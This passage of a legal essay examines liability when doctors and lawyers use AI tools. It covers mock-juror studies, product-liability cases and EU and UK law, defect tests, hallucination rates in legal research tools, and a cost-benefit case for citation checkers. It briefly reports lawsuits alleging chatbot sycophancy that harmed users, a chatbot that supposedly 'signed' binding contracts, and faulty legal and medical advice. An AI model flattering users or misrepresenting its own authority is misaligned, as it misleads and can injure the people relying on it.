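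Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference. Rejecting standard advice lowered Americans' ratings of the doctor by 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the original experiment. German physicians were more lenient overall, but rejecting standard advice lowered their ratings by a similar 0.72 points.

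These two experiments measured how reasonable a decision seemed. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues instead asked for something closer to a verdict. Bettelheim (2026) repeated the study's main figures for Axios in November, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with brain damage. Another 682 read about a missed lung cancer, and the patient died. Each person read one of five versions of the case, then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from a radiology news site, gives the share who sided with the patient in each version:

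| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by 16.6 points in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed it, the share did not change significantly. Information about error rates helped the defence a lot in the brain bleed case but much less in the cancer case. The researchers suggested that participants might have seen one condition, or its outcome, as more severe than the other. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says people may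 mistakenly think AI is magic and never errs.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the same team published in March 2026. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions.

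Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

### The double bind

Some doctors' representatives, including the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argue that AI puts doctors in a double bind. The argument runs as follows:

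1. A doctor and an AI tool disagree, and the doctor must go with one or the other.
2. Either could be wrong, and the doctor cannot reliably tell which.
3. If the doctor follows bad advice and the patient suffers, the patient can say that a careful doctor would have noticed the error.
4. If the doctor rejects good advice and the patient suffers, the patient can say that a careful doctor would have heeded the warning.
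5. The court hears the case afterwards, when everyone knows who was right.

The doctor therefore risks a negligence claim either way, and cannot remove the risk by being more careful. Bernstein worries that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. This raises costs and makes patients anxious. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

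The experiments support the second premise fairly well, although the physicians who used CORA kept their correct answers about two-thirds of the time. The first premise is too narrow, because a doctor who disagrees with a tool can often repeat the scan or ask a colleague, which is sometimes good medical practice.

The risks of following and rejecting AI advice are also unequal. Mock jurors punished doctors mainly for rejecting advice. In the chemotherapy vignette, the doctor who accepted standard advice received the best rating, even though the advice was wrong for the patient. So a doctor who cares only about juries has a reason to follow the AI. Lawyers face the opposite pressure. Farris and Ayinde concerned lawyers who had trusted false material, and neither court criticised anyone for ignoring an AI tool. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks failing to use AI could be negligent, but this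 is still a prediction.

Negligence law offers another answer, because it requires doctors only to act reasonably on what they knew at the time. A court can therefore excuse a doctor who followed bad advice or rejected good advice. The third and fourth premises establish that the patient can accuse the doctor, but the accusation may still fail. Even so, a claim can leave a doctor worrying for years, and jurors may struggle to set aside what happened to the patient. Some of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI may also be fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm had a warning that a radiologist working without AI never received.

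Vignettes are also a poor substitute for trials. Participants read a short text alone, without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors, and the vignettes leave no doubt that the doctor's decision caused the harm. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge the lack of expert testimony and point out that most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But what a jury would probably decide affects what each side will accept, so the findings could matter even in cases that settle. In England, a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury. The results from German physicians suggest that expertise does not remove the preference for doctors who follow AI, though they came from four academic hospitals and may differ from the experts whom courts appoint.

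The experiments also start from a patient who has already suffered harm, so they leave out how often AI prevents harm. In the brain bleed case, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 72.9% did when the AI had found the bleed. If every missed bleed went to trial, a hospital whose AI cut missed bleeds by more than about 23% would lose fewer cases, even if jurors sided with patients at the higher rate in all the remaining cases. An individual radiologist could still be more likely to lose any one case.

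Finally, doctors have always had to weigh advice that might be wrong. A laboratory result can contradict what a doctor sees in the patient, and a consultant can recommend a treatment that the doctor doubts. Doctors can be sued for following such advice or for rejecting it, and they have managed without a special rule for these cases. On this view, AI is one more fallible source, and doctors should treat it as they treat the others.

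The comparison is good when the tool has a known error rate, as many laboratory tests do. It is weaker for a chatbot that answers questions of every kind, because its accuracy on one kind is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A doctor can also question a consultant about their reasoning and learn over the years how far to trust them. A consultant owes the patient a duty of care, so a patient harmed by careless advice can sue the consultant. The patient cannot sue an AI tool, and a claim against its maker may depend on whether the law treats the tool as a product.

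## Product and damage: which tools and losses product liability covers

Before a court asks whether an AI tool was defective, a claimant who relies on strict liability must show that the tool is a product and that the loss is recoverable. Courts and legislators have argued mostly about the meaning of "product", which is slowly widening to include software. The rules on damage are less debated but exclude more claims, including almost all those that a lawyer's or accountant's client would want to bring.

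### Charts, mushrooms and bail decisions

Product liability law traditionally covered physical objects. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Something intangible can also qualify if people distribute and use it in much the same way. State courts need not follow this definition. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), which surveys American cases before turning to Europe, finds that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

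AI tools for professionals do harm mostly through the information they provide, and American courts were deciding cases about harmful information long before AI. The leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) arose from a plane crash near Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart for pilots showed the approach to the airport from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to share a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a defective product, although every word and figure on it was correct. A client could make a similar argument about version C of the release memo, which cites its sources accurately but is misleading as a whole.

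In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska, killing the crew. The government had designed the faulty approach procedure, and the chart publisher Jeppesen had reproduced it accurately. Jeppesen was still strictly liable because it had turned the government's text into its own chart. By the same reasoning, the maker of a legal drafting tool might not escape liability by blaming the company that supplied the model.

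The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view of a book in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, partly because strict liability might deter people from publishing. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be more like the chart when it fails to work as designed.

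An AI-written legal memo has something in common with both. It consists of prose and opinion, and a lawyer has time to question it, unlike a pilot about to land. But the tool produces it for one user and one set of facts, to do a particular job. Liability for a private memo would also threaten publishing less than liability for a book would.

In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a decision-making tool was not a product under New Jersey law. The tool was a scoring formula that helps New Jersey judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. A woman had sued the foundation behind it after a man released by a court allegedly murdered her son. The court gave two reasons: the foundation did not distribute the formula commercially, and the formula provided information and recommendations rather than anything like a physical good. A company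 that sells subscriptions to a legal or medical tool could rely only on the second reason.

### Garcia and the chatbot lawsuits

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is Garcia v. Character Technologies, from a federal trial court in Florida. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had allegedly become obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and she claimed that the app's design was defective. The company replied that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

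On 21 May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the claim. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product if the alleged defect was in its design, but not if it was in the ideas or expressions within the app. Failing to check users' ages, for example, is a design fault. An opinion a chatbot expresses is closer to the contents of the mushroom book.

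Version B of the release memo falls on the design side, because dropping a page has nothing to do with ideas. Versions A and C are harder to place because the harmful part of each is text, but the maker's training and testing choices made that text more likely. A client would therefore do better to attack those choices than the memo's wording. People suing OpenAI in California have taken this approach, alleging a "sycophantic design" that harmed users' mental health and safety, according to the National Law Review.

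Garcia carries limited authority because the judge decided only that the claim could proceed, and in July 2025 she refused permission for an immediate appeal. Courts have since reached mixed results on other digital products. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms. Law professor Mindy Duffourc points out that courts treated one online gambling application as a product in one state but not in another (Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). The maker of a legal research tool might likewise face strict liability in some states but not others.

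AI companies still dispute that product liability covers chatbots. In May 2026 Google argued that it does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court is coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, which could produce a more general answer.

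In most of these lawsuits, the person harmed had used the technology directly. When a doctor or lawyer uses an AI tool, the patient or client receives a professional service, and the court has to separate the tool from that service. European law deals with this problem more explicitly.

### Software and services in the European Union

The EU Product Liability Directive defines software as a product. This includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's own device or in the cloud. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it.

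The Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so the older rules still cover most tools already in use. However, under the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a substantial update can bring older software under the new rules. This could matter greatly for AI tools, because makers often replace the underlying model.

Each member state must also pass its own legislation by a deadline in December 2026 (Weightmans, *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*). If a state misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

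The recitals exclude information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this approach under the old rules in VI v KRONE-Verlag (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper that carried it.

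The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes improvements to EU law, uses horseradish to show where the exclusion might end:

- A social media platform displays a user's recipe with the wrong treatment time. The software has only passed on information, so the platform is not liable for a defective product.
- The platform's AI writes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong. The software generated the error, so the exclusion does not apply.
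- The AI selects the one wrong recipe from several correct ones, because its training has taught it to prefer the longest treatment time. The exclusion does not apply here either, because the software's selection caused the injury.

On this view, a legal database that displays a judgment containing the court's own typing error supplies information, so the exclusion applies. The exclusion does not cover a tool that invents a case, as in version A, and probably does not cover one that selects and weighs genuine cases badly, as in version C. The European approach may therefore apply to AI-written text that would count as ideas or expression under Garcia.

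Services are also outside the Directive, unless they are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The European Law Institute proposes to distinguish software as a tool from software that a business uses to deliver a service by asking who mainly uses it. Someone who buys a car uses a product, whereas a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses one. The institute suggests four questions:

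- Who chose this software over other ways of doing the job?
- Who decides when and how often to run it?
- Who enters the prompts or data?
- Who is primarily responsible for checking the output?

For the release memo, the answer to all four questions is the lawyer. The drafting tool is therefore a product when the client sues its maker, while the lawyer's advice remains a service. The institute reaches the same result for a hospital whose AI wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as cancer-free. The AI is a product in deciding the developer's liability, and the hospital's interpretation of the result is a service. If the maker's own staff ran the software on documents that law firms sent in and returned a finished report, the answers would change, and the firms would be buying a service.

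A hospital or firm that builds its own tool could count as its manufacturer. In Veedfald (2001), one Danish hospital made a defective fluid and another, run by the same public authority, used it for a transplant. The Court of Justice held that product liability could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid. The European Law Institute thinks the same reasoning might extend to software, but doubts that it would when the software is closely interwoven with a service. A hospital that only uses another company's product is not liable as its manufacturer, as the court confirmed in a 2011 case about a heated mattress that burned a patient during surgery.

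The institute calls its test tentative. Only the Court of Justice can settle how to distinguish software from a service, and it has not yet ruled on the new Directive.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and includes components of other products. Software inside a physical device is part of the goods. Software that a customer downloads or uses through a website is neither goods nor electricity, so it probably falls outside the Act.

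Patients harmed by the same software bug can have different legal claims, depending on how their hospital obtained the software. Suppose two hospitals use the same cancer-detection program. One bought a scanner with the program built in, and the other subscribes to it online. If the same bug makes the program miss a tumour at each hospital, only the first hospital's patient clearly has a product liability claim. The second hospital's patient would probably have to prove that the developer or the hospital was careless.

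The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as no longer fit for purpose, partly because of technologies such as AI. The Commission published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026, summarised in its *Product liability*. The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, however they reach the customer, and downloading would count as supply. The proposals would also add online marketplaces to the businesses that may have to pay.

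The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. For now, patients harmed by online tools in England will usually have to rely on negligence.

Northern Ireland has its own legislation, a 1987 order that applies the same regime as the Act, but the law there could diverge from the rest of the United Kingdom's before Parliament acts. The Windsor Framework, the agreement between the UK and the EU on Northern Ireland's trade after Brexit, keeps some EU product law in force there and provides for later replacements to that law. If the Framework extends to the new Directive, someone in Belfast could have a product liability claim over software when someone in London would not.

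### Which losses count

Even if a tool is a product, its maker does not have to pay for every loss it causes. Under the Directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for harm to a person's life, health, property or data. The table compares these rules with the 1987 Act and the Law Commission's main proposals.

| Loss | EU Directive | 1987 Act | Main reform proposals |
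|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Covered | Covered | Covered, with new rules on psychiatric harm |
| Property for both private and professional use | Covered | Covered only if mainly for private use | Covered |
| Property solely for professional use | Not covered | Not covered | No change listed |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Covered unless used professionally | Probably not covered | Covered |
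| Pure economic loss | Not covered | Not covered | No change listed |
| Discrimination in itself | Not covered | Not covered | No change listed |

Psychological harm counts as injury under the Directive only if it is medically recognised. A client who is anxious about a failed lawsuit cannot claim for the anxiety, but one who develops clinical depression might be able to.

The Directive's rules for property and data differ, which affects people who work for themselves. Suppose faulty software ruins a self-employed accountant's laptop, which holds both client records and family photographs. The accountant can claim for the laptop, because it was not used solely for work, and for the photographs, because they are private data. Theliability does not extend to the client records, because the Directive excludes data put to any professional use. The 1987 Act would not cover the laptop if the accountant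 had bought it mainly for work.

A claimant can recover financial loss if it results from a protected kind of harm. Suppose the bug in version B affects a medical records tool as well as the lawyer's drafting tool. At a hospital, the records tool drops the page that lists a patient's allergies. A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction and loses €12,000 in wages while recovering. The patient can claim the wages because the injury caused the loss. The lawyer's client also loses €12,000, in legal fees and costs, because the drafting tool dropped a page of the release. This is pure economic loss, so the client cannot recover it from the maker under the Directive.

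The Directive excludes purely financial losses partly because product liability is concerned with safety. A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The European Law Institute distinguishes this from usefulness, meaning how well a product does its job. It argues that if disappointing performance were enough, makers would become liable for financial losses of every kind. It gives the example of an investor who loses money because of faulty investment software and cannot claim under the Directive, however serious the fault.

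American law reaches a similar result through the economic loss rule, which generally bars product liability claims for purely financial losses. The US Supreme Court explained why in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), which concerned ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that contract law is the better remedy when a product disappoints its buyer, because the parties can agree in advance who bears the risk and adjust the price. The court also worried that manufacturers might otherwise owe huge sums to people far removed from the original sale. American law is more generous about business property, though, and a firm can usually claim if a defective product damages other equipment it owns.

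These justifications work less well for a lawyer's client, who never had a chance to negotiate with the maker of the drafting tool. Professional advice about money also has little to do with physical safety, and a legal tool can fail as badly as possible without injuring anyone or damaging property. There is still a serious argument for the exclusion, because one wrong answer about tax or contract law could affect thousands of businesses, and their combined losses might be too large for any maker to insure.

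Both covered and excluded losses can arise within the same profession. A patient who pays for an unnecessary scan after a false alarm has lost money but may have suffered no injury. An architect's client has a much stronger product claim if a design tool's error brings down a ceiling on someone than if it makes an office too small to rent out. Overall, though, the rules favour patients, who mostly fear injury, over the clients of lawyers and accountants, who mostly fear losing money. In addition, many accountants' clients are companies, which cannot claim under the Directive.

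The Directive excludes discrimination for a different reason. Discrimination is a legal wrong even when the victim loses no money, and separate laws deal with it. Under the Directive's recitals, it should not give rise to liability on its own, and the European Law Institute lists it among the harms typical of AI that the Directive will often fail to cover. In version D, the disfavoured claimants' losses are financial and unequal treatment is not a protected form of damage, so the Directive would not help them even if they could prove the bias.

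### Suing over bad contracts

Claimants who have lost only money can try other kinds of claim, as in Craddock v. OpenAI, filed in a federal court in California on 7 July 2026. The claimant owns a bridal design business and paid for a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025. Her complaint, as described in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT drafted incomplete or inconsistent confidentiality agreements, and that she sent them to manufacturers believing they protected her designs better than they did.

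She also describes a conversation from midnight to 5 a.m. in which she asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It allegedly provided an electronic signature and told her this was binding under federal law.

Her lawyers have used several legal theories that do not depend on an injury:

- misrepresentation: OpenAI carelessly or deliberately misled customers about what ChatGPT could do;
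- failure to warn: it did not tell them that the advice was unreliable;
- consumer protection: its conduct broke laws in California and Colorado;
- breach of contract: it should honour the agreement that ChatGPT purported to sign.

Misrepresentation suits a claim for financial loss because the law compensates people who lose money by relying on a false statement. The claimant must identify what OpenAI told her, not just show that the agreements were bad. The complaint alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant. The contract claim looks harder because she would have to show that a chatbot could bind the company that runs it.

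She may also struggle to prove a loss. The complaint refers to commercial risk, delay and vulnerable intellectual property, but a vulnerable design is worth less only if the weakness has some practical effect. If a manufacturer had copied a dress and taken sales from her, she could calculate her loss.

A Florida pastor who sued OpenAI in the same month alleges a more conventional injury. He says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He must still show that ChatGPT is a product and that it caused the delay, but the economic loss rule should not bar his claim.

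Craddock's theories would be much less useful to the client in the release memo. Craddock bought the subscription herself and can point to OpenAI's promises to its customers, but the client has no contract with the maker of the drafting tool and probably never saw its advertising. The law firm has the contract, so it is in a better position to sue the maker to recover what it has to pay the client.

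## Defect: when the tool itself is at fault

A tool that counts as a product can harm someone without being defective. Scalpels cut people, and useful drugs have side effects. To win a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the tool was less safe than the law requires. Courts developed their tests for defects mainly in cases about bottles, cars and medicines.

### Three kinds of defect in American law

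American courts recognise three kinds of defect, which Sharkey explains by comparing a product with its blueprint:

- manufacturing defect: the product departs from its blueprint, like a bottle with a crack in it;
- design defect: the product matches its blueprint, but the blueprint is unreasonably dangerous;
- warning defect: the maker failed to tell users about a risk that is not obvious.

The software bug in version B of the release memo is closest to a manufacturing defect, because the maker intended the tool to read every page. But every customer runs the same code, so there is no sound copy to compare with the faulty one, and a court might call the bug a design defect instead.

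The invented case in version A is harder to describe as a departure from the product's intended design. A language model produces true and false citations by the same process, predicting what text is likely to come next, so a false one doesn't mean that any part has broken. The claimant will therefore usually have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective.

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, which an earlier Restatement adopted in 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the benefits of the design against its dangers. The 1998 Restatement also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk. Sharkey reports that this stricter version has not spread widely,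 although most courts now use some form of risk-utility test. Even where the law does not require an alternative, a claimant who can point to one has a much stronger case.

The consumer expectations test works poorly for professional tools. A patient has no expectations about a radiology program they have never heard of. Lawyers do have expectations about drafting tools, but after years of publicity about invented citations, they expect some citations to be invented. A maker's legal position could therefore improve as its tool's failings become better known.

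*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* nonetheless argues for a version of this test. It objects to a "perfection tax", under which makers would pay for every failure, however carefully they had designed the system. It proposes defining a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations, which it considers the original meaning of the 1965 rule. A tool that reads only eleven pages of a twelve-page contract has clearly malfunctioned. But the proposal leaves the hardest question open, because whether a tool has malfunctioned when one citation in a thousand is false depends on how reliable its users were entitled to think it was.

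Mindy Duffourc, whose work Legal Theory Blog summarises, thinks the difficulty comes from applying tests for static objects to products that behave. A court can examine a cracked bottle, but a drafting tool may cite a nonexistent case one day and answer the same question correctly the next. Duffourc points out that the law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies but none for the behaviour of products.

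One response is to examine the system's design instead of the individual answer. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* separates liability for what an AI system said from liability for what its designers permitted it to say, and describes the former as practically uninsurable because every conversation is different. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) identifies the design defect in Nippon Life's lawsuit as the lack of any mechanism to make ChatGPT refuse to tell Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong. The article compares this to infinite scroll and the timing of notifications, which were also engineering choices, in the lawsuits against Meta. Refusing to give legal conclusions is a plausible alternative design for a public chatbot, but it would ruin a drafting tool for lawyers, who pay for those conclusions.

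### Safety and proof in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies one test to every kind of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses, and any ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so bad publicity about hallucinations does not automatically lower it.

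Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A doctor who skims the fortieth AI summary of the day is in much the same position, and the maker could hardly call this unforeseeable. The recitals also state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

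The Directive eases the claimant's burden of proof with several presumptions. Take the hospital records tool that dropped the page listing a patient's allergies, after which a doctor prescribed penicillin. The patient could use the following rules:

- disclosure: if the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as error logs, and will presume a defect if the maker fails to do so;
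- safety rules: the court presumes a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- obvious malfunction: the court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury;
- typical harm: once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind;
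- complexity: if proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and a medical record with a missing page seems comparable once somebody notices. The rule on complexity could matter more for errors inside a model. The recitals do not require the claimant to explain how an AI system works, or even how this makes the case hard to prove. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the hospital scanned the record without the allergy page.

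Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. This defence will not cover hallucinations, which makers have known about for years. A maker also cannot avoid liability by proving that the fault was introduced later by a software update it controlled.

### The English test and its possible reform

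England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has a similar test, based on the safety people generally are entitled to expect. The Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* says that the test is objective and that courts assess a product's risks as of the time of supply, without hindsight. But the Act has no equivalent of the Directive's presumptions. The Law Commission has heard that it is unclear what courts should consider when assessing safety, and says that claimants may struggle to prove defect and causation in complex technical cases.

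Its provisional proposals would give courts a more structured framework for deciding what counts as a defect. They would also introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. This wording might be narrower than the Directive's, which refers to excessive difficulties. Proving a fault inside a machine-learning system may be excessively difficult in nearly every case, which would make the difficulty hard to call exceptional.

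### How often legal tools are wrong

Makers of AI tools know that some outputs will be false, and they can estimate how many. The best-known measurements for legal research, which the court cited in Farris, come from the Stanford-led study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) and are now mainly of historical interest. The study tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters after some providers had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, less often than GPT-4. These rates include any answer that was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it, not only answers that cited invented cases.

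LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not test CoCounsel or Protégé, a newer LexisNexis product. The tested products also changed during the research.

A later comparison by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested tools from July 2025. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that the legal tools were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT with web search 80%. These figures also measure whole answers, which can be wrong without containing a false citation. They are more than a year old, and the models have improved since.

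LLRX also reports that law students in the *AI-Powered Lawyering* trial who used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves documents before it writes, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Students with a reasoning model that did not retrieve documents wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. People make such errors without AI too, so a maker can fairly object to its tool being compared with perfection.

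### Is a known error rate a defect?

Under any of these tests, a known error rate is not in itself a defect. Suppose a screening tool misses 5% of tumours, while radiologists working alone miss 12% and the best rival product misses 4%. Few people would call the tool unsafe, and under the Directive the existence of a better product does not by itself make it defective. But if every rival missed only 0.5%, a court might conclude that patients were entitled to expect a rate closer to that.

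European courts already consider failure rates when deciding whether a product is defective. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from a group that failed significantly more often than normal. The Court of Justice held that such devices could be defective without proof that the particular patient's device was faulty. In England, much of the argument in Gee v DePuy (2018) was about whether metal-on-metal hip implants failed more often than comparable ones. The High Court rejected the claims.

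The pacemaker ruling applies well to software because everyone using the same version runs the same program. But claimants must still prove causation. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed, for example, must show that the tool missed it and that earlier treatment would have helped.

An AI tool is sometimes better compared with a human professional than with another product. The law firm Epstein Becker Green suggests in *Built to Blame* that courts may eventually consider whether AI providers exercised a professional level of care in designing and maintaining their services. If a tool does work that a junior lawyer would otherwise do, the lawyer's error rate is an obvious benchmark. But the tool could make fewer errors than the lawyer and still contain a flaw that its maker could have fixed at almost no cost.

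### A £2 checker

American courts have long used cost to judge whether a precaution was reasonable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The risk-utility test involves a similar comparison.

Suppose one in 200 AI-drafted memos contains a false citation that the lawyer misses, and each such citation costs somebody £40,000. The expected loss is £200 a memo. An automatic citation checker would cost the maker £2 a memo and catch 90% of these errors, preventing £180 of that loss, so leaving it out looks unreasonable.

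That conclusion survives large changes to the figures, though not all of them:

| Assumptions | Loss prevented per memo | Cost per memo | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | £180 | £2 | Yes |
| Only one memo in 20,000 has an unnoticed error | £1.80 | £2 | No |
| Each error costs only £400 | £1.80 | £2 | No |
| The checker catches only 0.5% of unnoticed errors | £1 | £2 | No |
| Three false alarms a memo, at £50 each | £180 | £152 | Yes |
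| Four false alarms a memo, at £50 each | £180 | £202 | No |

The first three changes that reverse the answer are extreme, but the last is realistic. Ten minutes of a lawyer's time costs £50 at £300 an hour, and a checker that has trouble with abbreviations or unusual formatting could easily raise four false alarms in a memo with 30 citations. False alarms were also a problem for GPT-5 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A maker accused of leaving out a checker would do better to produce evidence about false alarms than to argue over £2.

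A checker that finds 90% of all false citations may find a much smaller share of those that lawyers miss, if both tend to spot the same obvious errors. But at £2 a memo, it would only have to catch one in a hundred of the false citations lawyers miss to pay for itself.

The original figures already allow for lawyers' checks, which makers may argue make the checker unnecessary. If the tool puts a false citation in one memo in ten and lawyers catch 95% of them, one memo in 200 still contains a false citation. The £2 checker would be a waste of money only if lawyers missed no more than about one false citation in 1,800, which is far better than professionals managed in most of the experiments on automation bias.

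A tool can also be worth using and still have a defective design. If the drafting tool saves £500 of a lawyer's time on each memo, it is worth using even with an expected loss of £200. But the tool would save the same £500 with the checker installed, so its usefulness doesn't justify leaving the checker out.

A client could rarely recover the £40,000 through product liability, because the loss is purely financial, but the same arithmetic applies to a medical tool whose errors injure patients.

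### The Architectural Defect Doctrine

Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, make a more ambitious argument about design. They wrote in response to Farris, and object that Thomson Reuters faced no consequences. Their Architectural Defect Doctrine would make legal AI vendors strictly liable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Commercial legal AI tools are products.
2. Vendors deliberately chose a stochastic generative architecture, one that composes text partly by chance, for high-stakes legal research.
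3. A feasible alternative exists that would fabricate nothing.
4. Choosing a dangerous design when a feasible safer one exists is a design defect.
5. Vendors are therefore strictly liable for the harm that fabricated output causes.

The first premise is plausible but unsettled. The second fairly describes tools that write drafts, although lawyers would not have bought a tool that didn't write them. The fourth follows the 1998 Restatement closely, provided that the alternative keeps most of the product's benefits. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

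An ordinary legal search engine does not fabricate material, because it only displays existing documents. It also cannot draft text, so it is a different product rather than a safer version of an AI drafting tool. A tool that retrieves real documents before generating text can still draft, but Magesh and colleagues found that retrieval does not eliminate errors.

A better candidate is a tool that lets the model write the argument but checks citations and quotations with ordinary software. Before the lawyer saw the draft, the software would look up each case in a database, compare each quotation with the source character by character, and delete or mark anything that did not match. If the database is complete, no invented case or false quotation could reach the lawyer unmarked. This would have stopped version A and all three false quotations in Farris.

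A character-by-character check of quotations would not have stopped the brief in Farris from misdescribing what the earlier courts had decided, because it cannot detect that kind of error. Catching it requires understanding both the decision and the sentence describing it, and a language model used for this can also make mistakes. Version C would pass the check too, since its quotations are accurate.

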